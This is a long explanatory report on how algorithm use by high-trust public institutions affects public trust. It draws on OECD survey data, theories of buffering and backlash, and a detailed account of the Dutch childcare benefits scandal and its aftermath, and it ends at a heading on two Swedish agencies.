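# How the use of AI by high-trust public institutions affects public trust

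## What institutional trust is, how it is measured, and two predictions about failure

Public authorities use artificial intelligence (AI), and many simpler computer programs, to calculate taxes, pay benefits, choose whom to check for fraud and draft documents. The Nordic countries and the Netherlands adopted such systems early, and people there have more confidence in their courts and police than people in most other rich countries. Some of the systems failed badly, leading authorities to accuse innocent people of fraud or demand money from people who did not owe it. Researchers have made two opposite predictions about how such a failure affects public trust. High trust may lead people to excuse the failure, or it may make the failure feel like a betrayal, so that trust falls further than it would in a less trusting country.

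There is little direct evidence. Parviainen, Koski and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed ten studies of automated decisions in public services and found very few that looked at how the systems affected citizens' trust in public administration. They also cite a count of more than 60 automation projects that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States cancelled or paused. They write that such scandals can produce deep distrust of both the administration and the system. This is a reasonable expectation, but only surveys taken before and after a scandal can show whether trust fell.

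### Trust and trustworthiness

Institutional trust is people's expectation that a public body will act competently, honestly and fairly even when they cannot check. A taxpayer who recalculated every assessment would not need trust, but most people cannot do that, especially when a computer has applied rules they have never seen. *Drivers of trust over time* (OECD, 2026) similarly defines trust as the belief that a person or institution will behave in the positive way one expects. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, runs the largest regular survey on the subject. Social trust is separate from institutional trust and is the belief that most other people are honest. Nordic populations score very high on social trust, and it tends to go together with institutional trust, but Parviainen and colleagues report that researchers still do not know how strong the link is or which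 of the two causes the other.

Trustworthiness is whether an institution deserves the trust it gets. An agency with a flawed fraud model may keep its good reputation for years because nobody outside has seen the model, and an agency that has repaired its systems may stay unpopular. A fall in trust after a scandal is therefore not harmful in itself. Parviainen and colleagues cite the political scientist Russell Hardin, who held that doubt and distrust are appropriate towards a government that performs poorly. They also cite research on the opposite error, in which people who face procedures they cannot understand compensate for their lack of power by trusting the authorities more than is justified. So if high trust does soften the reaction to failure, it protects careless agencies as well as unlucky ones.

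### Politicians, civil service, agency, technology

People's answers to a question about trust depend on whom or what the question names. When public institutions use algorithms, four objects of trust matter: the politicians who order a system, the civil service as a whole, the agency that runs the system, and the technology itself.

Trust in a country's institutions tends to rise and fall together, according to the OECD, with larger swings for the national government than for the rest. But ratings can also move in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Norwegians who trust the national government rose from 48% to 57%, while the share who trust the civil service fell from 54% to 50%. One reason is that people judge the two on different grounds. In the OECD's statistical analysis, trust in the national government correlates mainly with views on large policy decisions, such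 as whether ministers use the best evidence. Trust in the civil service correlates just as much with views on everyday dealings, such as whether administrative services are satisfactory, benefit applications are handled fairly and personal data is used legitimately. A benefits algorithm affects those dealings, so any damage to trust should appear in ratings of the agency or the civil service before ratings of the government. But the analysis shows only correlation, and people who already trust officials probably also judge their services more kindly.

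A single agency can rate poorly in a state that people otherwise trust. Sweden's Public Employment Service has for years come at or near the bottom when Swedes rate their agencies, and it lacks the goodwill that Swedish courts have. Pollsters often summarise such ratings with a balance measure, the percentage who say an agency does its job well minus the percentage who say it does its job badly. This measure is useful when many people have no opinion. An agency that 40% rate well and 10% rate badly scores +30, while one that 45% rate well and 40% rate badly scores only +5, even though more people rate it well.

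People can trust an institution far more than they trust the AI it uses. *Trust-Affording Action* (Rannisto and Vainionpää, 2025), a study of how Finns deal with automated public services, cites a survey by Finland's Digital and Population Data Services Agency in which only 15% of Finns trusted AI services in 2023 and 19% in 2024. In 2025, 69% of Finns trusted their civil service. The two surveys used different questions, so the gap can't be measured exactly, but it is very large. A similar gap appears across the OECD. In 2025, 52% of people thought it likely that government agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes, 20 percentage points more than the share who believed governments would protect personal information when using AI (OECD, *Trust in government*). The OECD (2026) also found that 43% were confident that government use of AI will lead to more tailored services, and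 fewer were confident that it will be fair, transparent or careful with private information.

How much these doubts matter depends on whether people judge the tool or the institution behind it. Rannisto and Vainionpää cite earlier work suggesting that citizens' trust in AI is largely trust in the organisations that use it. If so, people are more likely to trust an AI system when a respected agency uses it, but the agency puts its reputation at risk by doing so.

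### Which countries count as high-trust

In 2025, mostly between September and November, the OECD asked people in 33 member countries how much they trust each institution on a scale from 0 to 10. It counts answers from 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust. The table gives the share of people with high or moderately high trust in 2023 and 2025, with the average of the 29 countries that took part in both years.

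| | National government | National civil service | Police | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 44% → 44% | 44% → 43% | 69% → 73% | 75% → 77% |
| Finland | 47% → 50% | 62% → 69% | 87% → 89% | 74% → 75% |
| Netherlands | 44% → 39% | 52% → 47% | 76% → 73% | 72% → 70% |
| Norway | 48% → 57% | 54% → 50% | 77% → 78% | 77% → 76% |
| Sweden | 43% → 42% | 42% → 41% | 70% → 69% | 64% → 65% |
| OECD average | 40% → 41% | 46% → 46% | 63% → 63% | 54% → 55% |

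All five countries are clearly above average in trust in the police and courts. Only Finland is far above average in trust in the civil service, and Denmark and Sweden are below average. Trust in the Dutch government is now slightly below average. These countries' reputation as high-trust societies therefore rests more on their legal institutions and on social trust than on trust in the officials who administer benefits. When a particular agency fails, the relevant trust is the trust people had in that agency beforehand, and the country's reputation is a poor proxy for it.

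The cut-off at 6 also means the published percentage misses some changes in trust. A person who drops from 9 to 6 after a scandal still counts as trusting, while one who drops from 6 to 5 does not. If the most trusting people react most strongly, which is one of the two predictions, part of their reaction might not show up in the percentage.

### The buffering prediction

The idea that trust works as a cushion comes from the political scientist David Easton, who set it out in the 1960s and returned to it in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). Easton distinguished specific support, which is approval of what the people in office are doing now, from diffuse support, which is attachment to the institutions themselves. Specific support rises and falls with officials' decisions. Diffuse support builds up over years into what Easton called a reservoir of goodwill, which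 does not depend on any single decision.

If a tax agency's algorithm sends out thousands of wrong bills, the theory predicts that people will think worse of the agency's management. Those with a large reserve of trust will treat the bills as an exception, still expect decent treatment, and return to their old opinion once the agency corrects the error. People with little reserve will see the bills as proof of what they already suspected. Repeated failures should eventually drain even a large reserve. Buffering is the hypothesis that high prior trust makes people excuse or discount a failure.

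Tom Tyler, a psychologist who studied how people respond to police and courts, found some support for it around 1990. The best predictor of people's loyalty after an encounter with an authority was their loyalty before it. Loyal people also judged their treatment to be fairer, either because officials treated them better or because they interpreted the same treatment more favorably.

A recent test on politics in general is less favourable to the idea of a reserve. *The Underlying Structure of Political Support* (Menzner and Schweizer, 2026) used a German panel that questioned the same people in up to 29 rounds between October 2016 and October 2024. If a reserve protects people, a drop in satisfaction with the government should lower more basic attitudes, such as trust in parliament, less among those who had been satisfied before. For most attitudes, earlier satisfaction neither softened nor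 amplified the effect, though long dissatisfaction made a modest difference for a few. The more volatile attitudes also did not change before the deeper ones, as the reservoir image implies they should. A change in any attitude tended to bring later changes in the others, in the same direction. The study covers ordinary changes in national politics in one country, and an agency that wrongs its own clients is a different kind of shock. The result therefore counts against buffering as a general law but leaves open whether it occurs in particular scandals.

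### The backlash prediction

Brockner, Tyler and Cooper-Schneider reported the opposite pattern in two field studies in *The Influence of Prior Commitment to an Institution on Reactions to Perceived Unfairness* (1992). One followed employees who had kept their jobs after a round of layoffs, and compared their earlier commitment to the company with how fair they considered the rule for choosing whom to dismiss. The other followed citizens who had recently dealt with legal authorities. In both, people reacted worst when they had been highly committed and then felt that the institution had treated them unfairly. Backlash is the hypothesis that public trust works the same way, so a failure feels like a betrayal to people with high prior trust, and their trust falls further than other people's.

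Committed people can lose more trust than others without ending up angrier than everyone else. If a committed citizen drops from 9 to 6 on the OECD's scale and a sceptic drops from 4 to 3, the committed citizen has lost three times as much trust but still has twice as much left. Somebody who starts at 1 has hardly any room to fall. The natural control is a group of equally committed people who felt fairly treated, because the finding concerns the combination of high commitment and perceived unfairness, which high commitment alone cannot explain.

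The two predictions can be reconciled. Tyler's earlier work suggests that trust affects whether people see a treatment as unfair, while Brockner and colleagues describe how people react once they do. High trust could therefore make people slower to recognise a failure but react more negatively when they do. The type of failure would also matter. People can excuse a late payment as a mistake, but an accusation of fraud against an honest parent is much harder to excuse because it is a judgement on that person's character.

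These effects may not show up in national surveys. Brockner and colleagues studied people with first-hand experience, and few people in a national sample may have any. If an algorithm wrongs 20,000 of a country's 10 million adults, a survey of 1,000 adults will include two of them on average. Nearly everyone else in the sample will know about the case only from the news, if at all.

### Is trust easier to destroy than to build?

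In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is fragile because it grows slowly and one mishap can destroy it. This is a further reason to expect lasting damage, whatever level trust starts from. In his study, 103 college students read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant near their home and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news affected trust much more than good news. Almost the only good news with a strong effect was the creation of a local board with the legal power to shut the plant down. Slovic argued that events that destroy trust, such as an accident or a lie, are distinct and visible, while trust builds mostly through uneventful days when nothing goes wrong.

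The students were predicting their own reactions, and later studies found that the asymmetry depends on what people already believe. In 2002, George Cvetkovich and colleagues reported that people who already trusted a plant's managers read the same news more favourably than people who did not. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon studied attitudes to genetically modified food in Britain in 2004. Bad news again had the greater effect overall, most clearly among people in the middle, but people with firm views for or against mostly read each event in line with those views. These findings favour buffering, at least for people whose good opinion is firm, and suggest that a scandal affects undecided people most.

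### Three kinds of system

"Algorithm" covers systems that work, and fail, in different ways. Three kinds matter for trust in public agencies.

Fixed-rule automation applies instructions that people wrote in advance, such as "if the income is below this limit and the child lives at this address, pay this amount." The same facts always give the same result. Parviainen and colleagues say that most algorithmic systems in public services work this way. One of their examples is Norway's child benefit. A computer uses the national population register to identify eligible parents and awards them the benefit without an application. The automated rules did not cover some parents with the same entitlement, including single parents and citizens living abroad, who had to apply. A faulty rule treats everyone in the same position wrongly, and often nobody notices until enough of them complain.

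Risk scoring ranks people by how likely they are to have made an error or committed fraud, so that staff can check those ranked highest. Developers usually fit a statistical model to past cases. Because fraud is rare, even a useful model flags many innocent people. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 benefit recipients cheat, and a model flags 5,000 people, including 600 of the cheats. A random list of 5,000 would include only about 50 cheats, but inspectors using the model would still check 4,400 people who did nothing wrong. If past inspectors checked some groups more closely than others, the model will tend to repeat that pattern.

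Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose AI systems that write and analyse text. They produce wording that is probable given the enormous amounts of text they were trained on. Nobody writes their rules line by line, and the same request can give different answers. They typically fail by inventing facts or references in fluent text, which a hurried official may pass on. Because they can draft letters and policy papers as well as summarise cases, they are used in parts of government that never used algorithms before.

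For each kind of system, it also matters who decides. An automated decision is one that a computer makes about a person's case without a case worker. Parviainen and colleagues note that officials are rarely wholly absent from administrative decisions, but that an algorithm can still narrow what they can control. A risk score that only refers a file to an inspector is not an automated decision, though it may determine the outcome if the inspector always follows it. Assessing blame requires knowing both the kind of system and the official's role. Survey experiments in which people compare an algorithm with a human official have given mixed results, partly because the cases they present differ in both respects.

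### Telling a real fall in trust from noise

Ministers and commentators often say that a scandal has shattered public trust. Testing that claim requires asking the same survey question before and after the scandal, then checking whether the change is larger than chance would produce, whether trust in other agencies also moved, and what else happened that year.

Many claims about changes in trust fail because there is no earlier measurement. Agencies often start asking about trust only when they are in trouble, and trust that is low after a scandal may have been just as low a year earlier.

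Pollsters question only a sample of people, so their results vary by chance. With a random sample of *n* people and a share *p* who trust the agency, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 50% of 1,000 people trust the agency, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.031, so the true figure is probably between 47% and 53%. The margin for a change between two such surveys is larger, about 4.4 points, because both surveys have sampling error. A fall from 50% to 47% could therefore easily be due to chance. The balance measure also has a wider margin, around 5 points either way for a single survey of 1,000 people in which 45% rate an agency well and 25% rate it badly.

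The OECD's samples are larger. Its 2023 survey drew nearly 60,000 responses in 30 countries (OECD, 2024), or about 2,000 per country, so changes of a little over 3 points merit attention. The five-point fall in Dutch trust in the civil service meets that threshold, but the one-point falls in Denmark and Sweden do not. In most countries, however, the OECD fills quotas from online respondents instead of sampling at random. The formula assumes random sampling, so the threshold is best treated as a minimum for these surveys.

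Comparison with other institutions can help show whether a fall in trust has a local cause. Trust in Denmark's national government fell by 5 points between 2021 and 2023, while the average across 18 countries fell by 2.4 (OECD 2024, country note on Denmark). Only about half of the Danish fall was therefore particular to Denmark, and that half is within the margin of error. Comparison with other agencies in the same country needs more care. In the Netherlands, trust in the government, in parliament and in the civil service fell by 5 points each between 2023 and 2025. A common cause, such as a political crisis, would produce that pattern. So would spillover, in which a loss of trust spreads from one system or agency to others. Timing can help separate the two, since spillover should begin at the agency that failed and reach the others later. If trust in all the agencies drops at once, and drops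 no further at the failing agency than at the rest, the scandal is an unlikely cause.

Events outside the agency can outweigh every other influence on measured trust. Ipsos' *What Worries Denmark?* (2026), a monthly poll, found that a record 16.2% of Danes named trust in politicians as a leading worry in May 2026. The figure was 10.8% in June, after a new government had ended the longest wait for one in the country's history, 71 days. A poll on public algorithms taken that May would have reflected the public mood during the negotiations. The pandemic distorted measurements for longer. The OECD found that in many countries the COVID crisis seemed to raise trust in 2020 and 2021, and that trust often fell back by 2023. For any scandal that broke in those years, trust starts from an unusually high level, and some of the decline that followed would have happened without the scandal.

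## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, and most aggressively from 2013, the Dutch tax administration (the Belastingdienst) wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and made many more repay far more than they owed. For part of that time, it used a risk-scoring model that took nationality into account. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The case is useful for studying trust because the tax administration has surveyed taxpayers every year since 1994, both before and after the scandal.

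### How a small error became a large debt

Dutch parents buy childcare from private providers, and the state covers part of the cost, with a larger share for poorer households. The tax administration pays this benefit in advance, based on the parents' estimate of their income and childcare hours. After the year ends, it calculates the correct amount and reclaims any excess, so even careful parents often had to return some money.

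Officials read the law in a way that turned such corrections into ruinous debts. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if a mother could not prove that she had paid her whole share, officials ruled that she was entitled to no benefit for that year. Suppose childcare cost 12,000 euros, the benefit covered 10,000, and she could document only 1,500 of the remaining 2,000. A proportional rule would have reduced her benefit by about 4% and reclaimed roughly 400 euros. Under the all-or-nothing reading, she would have had to repay all 10,000. The law also had no hardship clause to allow exceptions when the result was plainly unfair, a gap the Netherlands Court of Audit warned about in 2006.

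The tax administration chose this reading, though the law did not require it, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld it for years. In October 2019 the Council reversed its position, although Parliament had not changed the rule, and decided that the agency could set the benefit in proportion to what a parent had paid.

Matters worsened after journalists revealed in 2013 that a gang had used Bulgarian citizens to claim Dutch benefits fraudulently, and parties on the left and right demanded tougher checks. The tax administration set up a team to find childminding agencies that organised fraud. When the team suspected an agency, it stopped the benefits of the parents who used it, without assessing each family or explaining why. In 2014 it did this to about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. Officials also labelled some 2,200 families as having acted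 with intent or gross negligence, which disqualified them from a personal payment plan. Simon Otjes writes in *The Dutch government has been rocked by scandal* that families marked as fraudsters could not get debt relief either. Some parents lost their homes or jobs, and authorities took some of their children into care.

### The risk model and its use of nationality

From 2013 the tax administration also used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should examine. Developers trained the model on past applications that officials had found correct or incorrect, and the model kept adjusting the weight of each risk factor as it processed new cases. The highest-scoring applications went to an official. One of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

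The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It found that the tax administration had also broken the law by keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationality that it did not need, and by using nationality to search for organised fraud. In 2022 the state secretary for finance acknowledged that the way his officials had selected people for checks was a form of institutional racism. He said that people with another nationality, single people and people with low incomes had been more likely to be checked.

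Accounts differ on whether the model made decisions or only advised on them. Some published accounts describe a system that stopped benefits automatically after trivial errors, such as a missing signature. The tax administration maintained that staff checked files by hand and that no benefit ended automatically. Even then, the human check was weak, because officials knew only that the model had rated a file as risky, not why. Someone who opens a file on that basis will probably look for a fault, and childcare paperwork usually contained one. Parents did not know the reason either, so they could not contest it.

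### Weighing the model against the law

Accounts also differ on how much the model mattered. Amnesty International made it the focus of a 2021 report on discrimination by algorithm, and foreign coverage often treats the affair as an AI scandal. Otjes describes the affair in terms of fraud policy, harsh penalties and the singling out of people with two nationalities, and never mentions a model. The parliamentary committee that investigated the affair in 2020 blamed lawmakers, ministers, the tax administration and the courts.

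Without the model, the Eindhoven families would still have lost their benefits, because that investigation began with a suspicion about their childminding agency. Ordinary checks would also have found parents with incomplete paperwork, and the all-or-nothing reading of the law would have ruined them too. If officials had used the model but reclaimed money in proportion to the error, the model would still have discriminated by exposing more innocent people with foreign passports to checks, but few of them would have ended up with debts they could never repay.

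It is hard to establish how many victims the model selected because the compensation scheme classifies parents by what officials did to them, not by how the agency selected them. Its categories include biased investigations, excessive recovery of benefits and wrongful labels of intent.

The practice lasted so long because of poor management. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, concluded in an internal memo that the agency had wronged the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensation.

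The law and the officials who administered it therefore caused most of the damage. The model influenced who was harmed and made discrimination harder to notice. People who lost trust were reacting largely to officials who had treated honest parents as cheats, and none of the surveys below separates that reaction from a reaction to the algorithm.

### The resignation and the number of victims

Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and at RTL News exposed the affair, together with the members of parliament Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt. According to Otjes, the government was very reluctant to release information and often blacked out pages of the memos it did release. The state secretary responsible for taxation resigned in December 2019. A year later the parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, which, according to Otjes, found that the state had breached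 basic principles of the rule of law and had given parliament incomplete and inaccurate information. On 14 January 2021 Lodewijk Asscher, who had been minister of social affairs in the previous cabinet, stepped down as leader of the Labour Party. The whole cabinet of Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned the next day, two months before a scheduled election, and stayed on as a caretaker government.

At that point the government expected to compensate about 9,000 families. Later accounts put the number of wrongly accused parents at 26,000, and by 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 victims among nearly 70,000 applicants. The 40,000 figure is probably too high, because the state had promised every recognised victim at least 30,000 euros, which encouraged applications and generous decisions. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug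 te betalen* (2026) reported that seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper *NRC* in June 2026 that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. If they are right, the true number of victims is closer to 20,000 than to 40,000.

### Ratings of the tax administration

The best evidence on trust is the tax administration's own annual survey, published in the *Fiscale Monitor 2025* (2025). Respondents grade the general performance of the agency, the Belastingdienst, from 1 to 10, as in Dutch schools, where 5 or below is a fail. The benefits branch, now a separate agency called Dienst Toeslagen, asks benefit recipients a similar question and publishes the results in its *Belevingsonderzoek toeslaggerechtigden en maatschappelijke intermediairs 2025* (2025). The table shows both series, with trust in the lower house of parliament for comparison.

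| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private taxpayers, average mark | 6.60 | 6.45 | 6.08 | 6.12 | 5.92 | 6.24 | 6.44 |
| Private taxpayers, failing marks | 20% | 22% | 31% | 30% | 32% | 28% | 21% |
| Tax advisers, average mark | 6.51 | 6.58 | 6.62 | 6.45 | 6.43 | 6.81 | 6.87 |
| Benefit recipients, average mark | 6.64 | 6.50 | 6.03 | 6.27 | 6.05 | 6.74 | 6.93 |
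| Benefit recipients, failing marks | 17% | 22% | 31% | 26% | 29% | 19% | 16% |
| People who trust the lower house | 40% | 53% | 42% | 30% | 29% | 31% | 25% |

Between 2019 and 2023, the share of private taxpayers giving a failing mark rose by 12 points, and the share giving an 8 or higher fell from 28% to 18%. The rise in failing marks was larger than sampling error would explain. The 2024 survey questioned 722 private taxpayers, and with samples of that size the margin of error for a change in that share is about 4.5 points. Subtracting the share of failing marks from the share of marks of 8 or higher gives a rough measure of balance, which fell from +8 in 2019 to −14 in 2023 and was back at +7 in 2025.

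The agency's ratings rose while it was doing the most harm, from 6.16 in 2016 to 6.60 in 2019 among private taxpayers and from 6.10 in 2015 to 6.64 in 2019 among benefit recipients. They fell once the public learned what had happened, by which time the Council of State had ended the all-or-nothing reading of the law. Few respondents can have experienced the abuse themselves, so most were judging from the news and their own dealings with the agency.

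Tax advisers are a useful comparison because they deal with the tax administration all the time. The average mark they gave it rose slightly between 2019 and 2021, while private taxpayers' marks fell by half a point. The agency's ordinary work therefore does not seem to have collapsed in those years, so the publicity is a more likely cause of the fall among private taxpayers. Advisers' marks fell later, and by less.

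Up to 2024, the survey also asked whether people associated the agency with traits such as reliable, careful, credible, strict and expert. The Belastingdienst's *Fiscale Monitor 2024* (2024) reports that, for all groups of respondents combined, scores for every trait except strict and expert fell between 2019 and 2021. People still thought the tax administration was competent but had more doubts about whether it was honest and careful, as one would expect after a scandal about the treatment of citizens. By 2024, private taxpayers' scores were recovering but had not returned to their 2019 level.

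Doubts about honesty are probably the more damaging kind. In *Vertrekken vanuit vertrouwen*, an essay the tax administration commissioned from Utrecht University, Bal and Stok (2024) reanalysed the survey data for 2015, 2019 and 2023. Of the qualities they examined, perceived integrity had the strongest link with trust in the agency, ahead of competence, while goodwill usually had no significant link. They also interviewed 19 citizens, several of whom named the scandal as a reason for distrust. One had parents on the tax administration's fraud blacklist and did not trust the agency at all. Others trusted the staff they spoke to on the phone but distrusted the institution. The interviews cannot show how much these people trusted the agency before the scandal.

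The scandal does not fully explain the agency's marks. The lowest came in 2023, more than two years after the cabinet resigned. In the meantime, the Supreme Court had ruled in December 2021 that the state's method of taxing savings was unlawful, which gave taxpayers an unrelated reason to rate the agency lower.

Private taxpayers gave the tax administration better marks for its work in 2025, but their score on the survey's separate measure of trust fell. The trust score averages people's agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements such as that the tax administration keeps its promises and treats equal cases equally. Private taxpayers scored 3.2 in 2021, 3.1 in 2022 and 2023, 3.2 in 2024 and 3.0 in 2025. The series began in 2021, so there is no score from before the scandal to compare these with. The tax administration shortened and partly reworded the list of statements in 2025, but it concluded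 that this does not fully explain the latest drop. The share of answers agreeing with the statements fell from 41% to 31%, while the share of neutral answers rose from 36% to 43%.

Benefit recipients, the group closest to the scandal, gave an average mark 0.6 lower in 2021 than in 2019, similar to the 0.5 drop among private taxpayers. The similar declines may reflect spillover from the benefits branch to the tax side of the same organisation, or a common cause. Benefit recipients' marks had also dipped to almost the 2021 level in 2015, before the scandal broke, when the average was 6.10 and 31% of marks were failing.

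Their recovery was stronger, and in 2025 the combined mark from recipients and the organisations that help them was the highest since the series began in 2010. Part of the increase may come from changes in the survey. The survey question used the name "Belastingdienst-Toeslagen" up to 2023 and "Dienst Toeslagen" from 2024, so it dropped the tax administration's name in the year that the average rose from 6.05 to 6.74. Recipients' trust score rose from 3.06 in 2023 to 3.51 in 2024 and 3.58 in 2025, but the agency changed many of the statements in 2024 and warns against comparing results from before and after.

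The recovery fits the buffering hypothesis, but the figures do not support the idea that prior goodwill prevented a fall. They are also not a proper test of backlash, because each round used a new sample. The share of good marks fell by about as much as the share of failing marks rose, which could mean that some people switched from good marks to failing ones or that everyone's marks dropped a little.

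### National trust and the other explanations

National trust figures are harder to connect with the scandal. In 2025, 21% of people aged 15 and over had a high or fair degree of trust in politicians, according to *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012*, published by the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands (CBS). That share had been 30% in 2019, when the scandal broke, and 40% in 2020. Trust in civil servants rose from 46% in 2019 to 50% in 2020, fell to 42% in 2022 and recovered to 47% by 2025.

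The scandal came out just before the pandemic, which first raised trust and then lowered it. *Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie* (Snel, Engbersen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed more than 50,000 people in five rounds. The share who trusted the national government fell from 69% in April 2020 to 29% in September 2021. Discontent with pandemic policy grew over the same months, and more discontented people trusted the government less. The researchers mention the benefits scandal as one of several issues that returned to public attention, but they did not ask respondents about it.

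The parliamentary report and the resignation fell between the survey rounds of November 2020 and April 2021. If the scandal had been a major cause of the decline, trust should have dropped more steeply in that interval. But the researchers found that trust declined at an almost constant rate throughout. The rounds were months apart, so a modest extra drop could still be hidden in the trend.

Snel and colleagues also found that people with more education began with more trust, but everyone's trust declined at about the same rate. High initial trust did not appear to slow or speed up the decline. But more than half of the respondents took part only once, and the researchers had to estimate their missing answers statistically, which may have hidden some differences.

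Other political events also gave people reasons for distrust. After the election of March 2021, the parties needed 299 days to form a government, the longest formation in Dutch history. During the talks, a photographer captured a negotiator's notes that suggested finding another job for Omtzigt, one of the two members of parliament who had exposed the scandal. Rutte denied having discussed him, then had to admit it. The scandal thus contributed to the formation crisis, and their effects on trust cannot be separated in the figures for that year. Two more cabinets collapsed, in 2023 and 2025, and the state faced anger over earthquake damage from gas extraction in Groningen.

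The tax administration's ratings departed partly from this national mood. In 2021 trust in the lower house was still slightly above its 2019 level because of the pandemic, while the tax administration's ratings had already fallen sharply. From 2023 to 2025 the agency's ratings recovered while trust in parliament declined further. Both differences suggest that the scandal had a separate effect on the agency. The evidence for a lasting effect on the wider civil service is weak, and the surveys conflict on recent years. Between 2023 and 2025 the OECD measured a 5-point fall in Dutch trust in the civil service, while CBS measured a 3-point rise.

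### Rutte's standing

Prime Minister Rutte resigned over the scandal but barely suffered from it politically. Writing soon after the resignation, Otjes found no sign in the polls that the affair had damaged Rutte or his liberal-conservative party, the VVD, which was on course to gain seats. The VVD did gain seats in the March 2021 election, remained the largest party and led the next government, again under Rutte. Otjes also notes that Rutte had pushed for ethnic profiling in fraud cases as a state secretary from 2002 to 2004, and that voters seemed largely to have forgotten this.

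Otjes attributes Rutte's continued support mainly to the many citizens who thought he had managed the pandemic well. Parties on the left and right had also backed the fraud measures, and the Labour leader was among those who stepped down, so voters who wanted to punish those responsible had no obvious party to turn against. Buffering could also explain this support, since supporters may have excused a leader they already liked. But polls on voting intentions measure a choice between rivals, and a voter can still prefer Rutte to his rivals while losing trust in the government. Snel and colleagues recorded a loss of trust in the government over those months.

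### Compensation in 2026

More than five years after the resignation, the state is still compensating victims. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* puts the expected budget at close to 12 billion euros, with thousands of objections still pending. State Secretary Palmen hopes to finish by the end of 2027. The government's progress report to parliament, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), states that officials had finished nearly all the assessments of who counts as a victim and had moved on to claims for additional damage.

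Those additional claims are now the bottleneck. One of the bodies that handles them, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, completes about 300 a month and needs to complete at least 675 to meet the target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Palmen has appointed a task force to speed up the process. In October, the government also sent parliament a bill that sets clearer steps and deadlines for municipal support for parents, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026).

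Some disputes have grown. In September EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported anger among families because the government would not, for now, reassess the files of all the children taken into care, although it had promised to. On 25 November a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for the harm suffered by the children of one affected parent. A week later three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, put questions to the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

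The tax administration's ratings recovered despite all this. Most taxpayers do not depend on the compensation scheme, so their higher ratings do not show how far victims have regained trust in the state.

### Court rulings and oversight of algorithms

A Dutch court had stopped another fraud-detection system before the cabinet fell. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts, and flagged addresses where fraud seemed likely. Municipalities and national agencies used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 the district court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but the state had kept the model and its risk indicators secret,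 so neither citizens nor judges could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The state did not appeal.

The groups that sued over SyRI challenged the whole system, and won without having to show that it had wrongly accused a particular person. But parents in the childcare benefits scandal had to contest their own debts one by one, and for years the courts ruled against them.

After the scandal, parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law. In December 2022 the government opened a public algorithm register, a website where public bodies describe the algorithms they use, their purpose and the data they draw on. Registration was initially voluntary, so the register omits many systems. It also does not show parents whether a model flagged their own file. Amsterdam had opened a city register in 2020, and later tested and abandoned its own welfare fraud model. The national surveys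 include no questions about the register, so evidence on whether such openness raises trust must come from the experiments on Dutch citizens and civil servants.

The government also created new supervisors. An inspectorate for taxes, benefits and customs began work in 2022 to examine how these services treat citizens and businesses. In 2023 the data protection authority gained a department that coordinates supervision of algorithms across the public and private sectors.

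The same authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has since turned to the selection tools that the tax administration still uses. Its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* explains that these algorithms pick out cases for extra attention, that some of them profile people, and that a partly automated decision then follows. In August 2025, in its *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the authority urgently asked the tax administration for a plan to test all these tools against the law, including Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Its supervision plan for 2026 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026) added that the tax administration must be able to justify its selection criteria objectively, to prevent discrimination.

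The tax administration delivered its plan on the deadline of 1 December 2025, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) confirmed in February. Teams with legal, technical and ethical expertise are to examine each tool and the process around it, including whether an official really intervenes and whether the same people are repeatedly selected for checks. The agency aimed to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risk to citizens and small businesses by 31 December 2026.

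Public bodies still use risk scoring. In *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026), the NPD, a network of Dutch public service agencies, called automated risk selection essential to its members' work but accepted that it requires care. By the summer of 2025, private taxpayers' ratings of the tax administration had almost returned to their 2019 level, although the agency had not yet drawn up its plan for testing the tools and outsiders could not know whether its remaining models were lawful.

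## Risk scoring and faulty sanctions at two Swedish agencies

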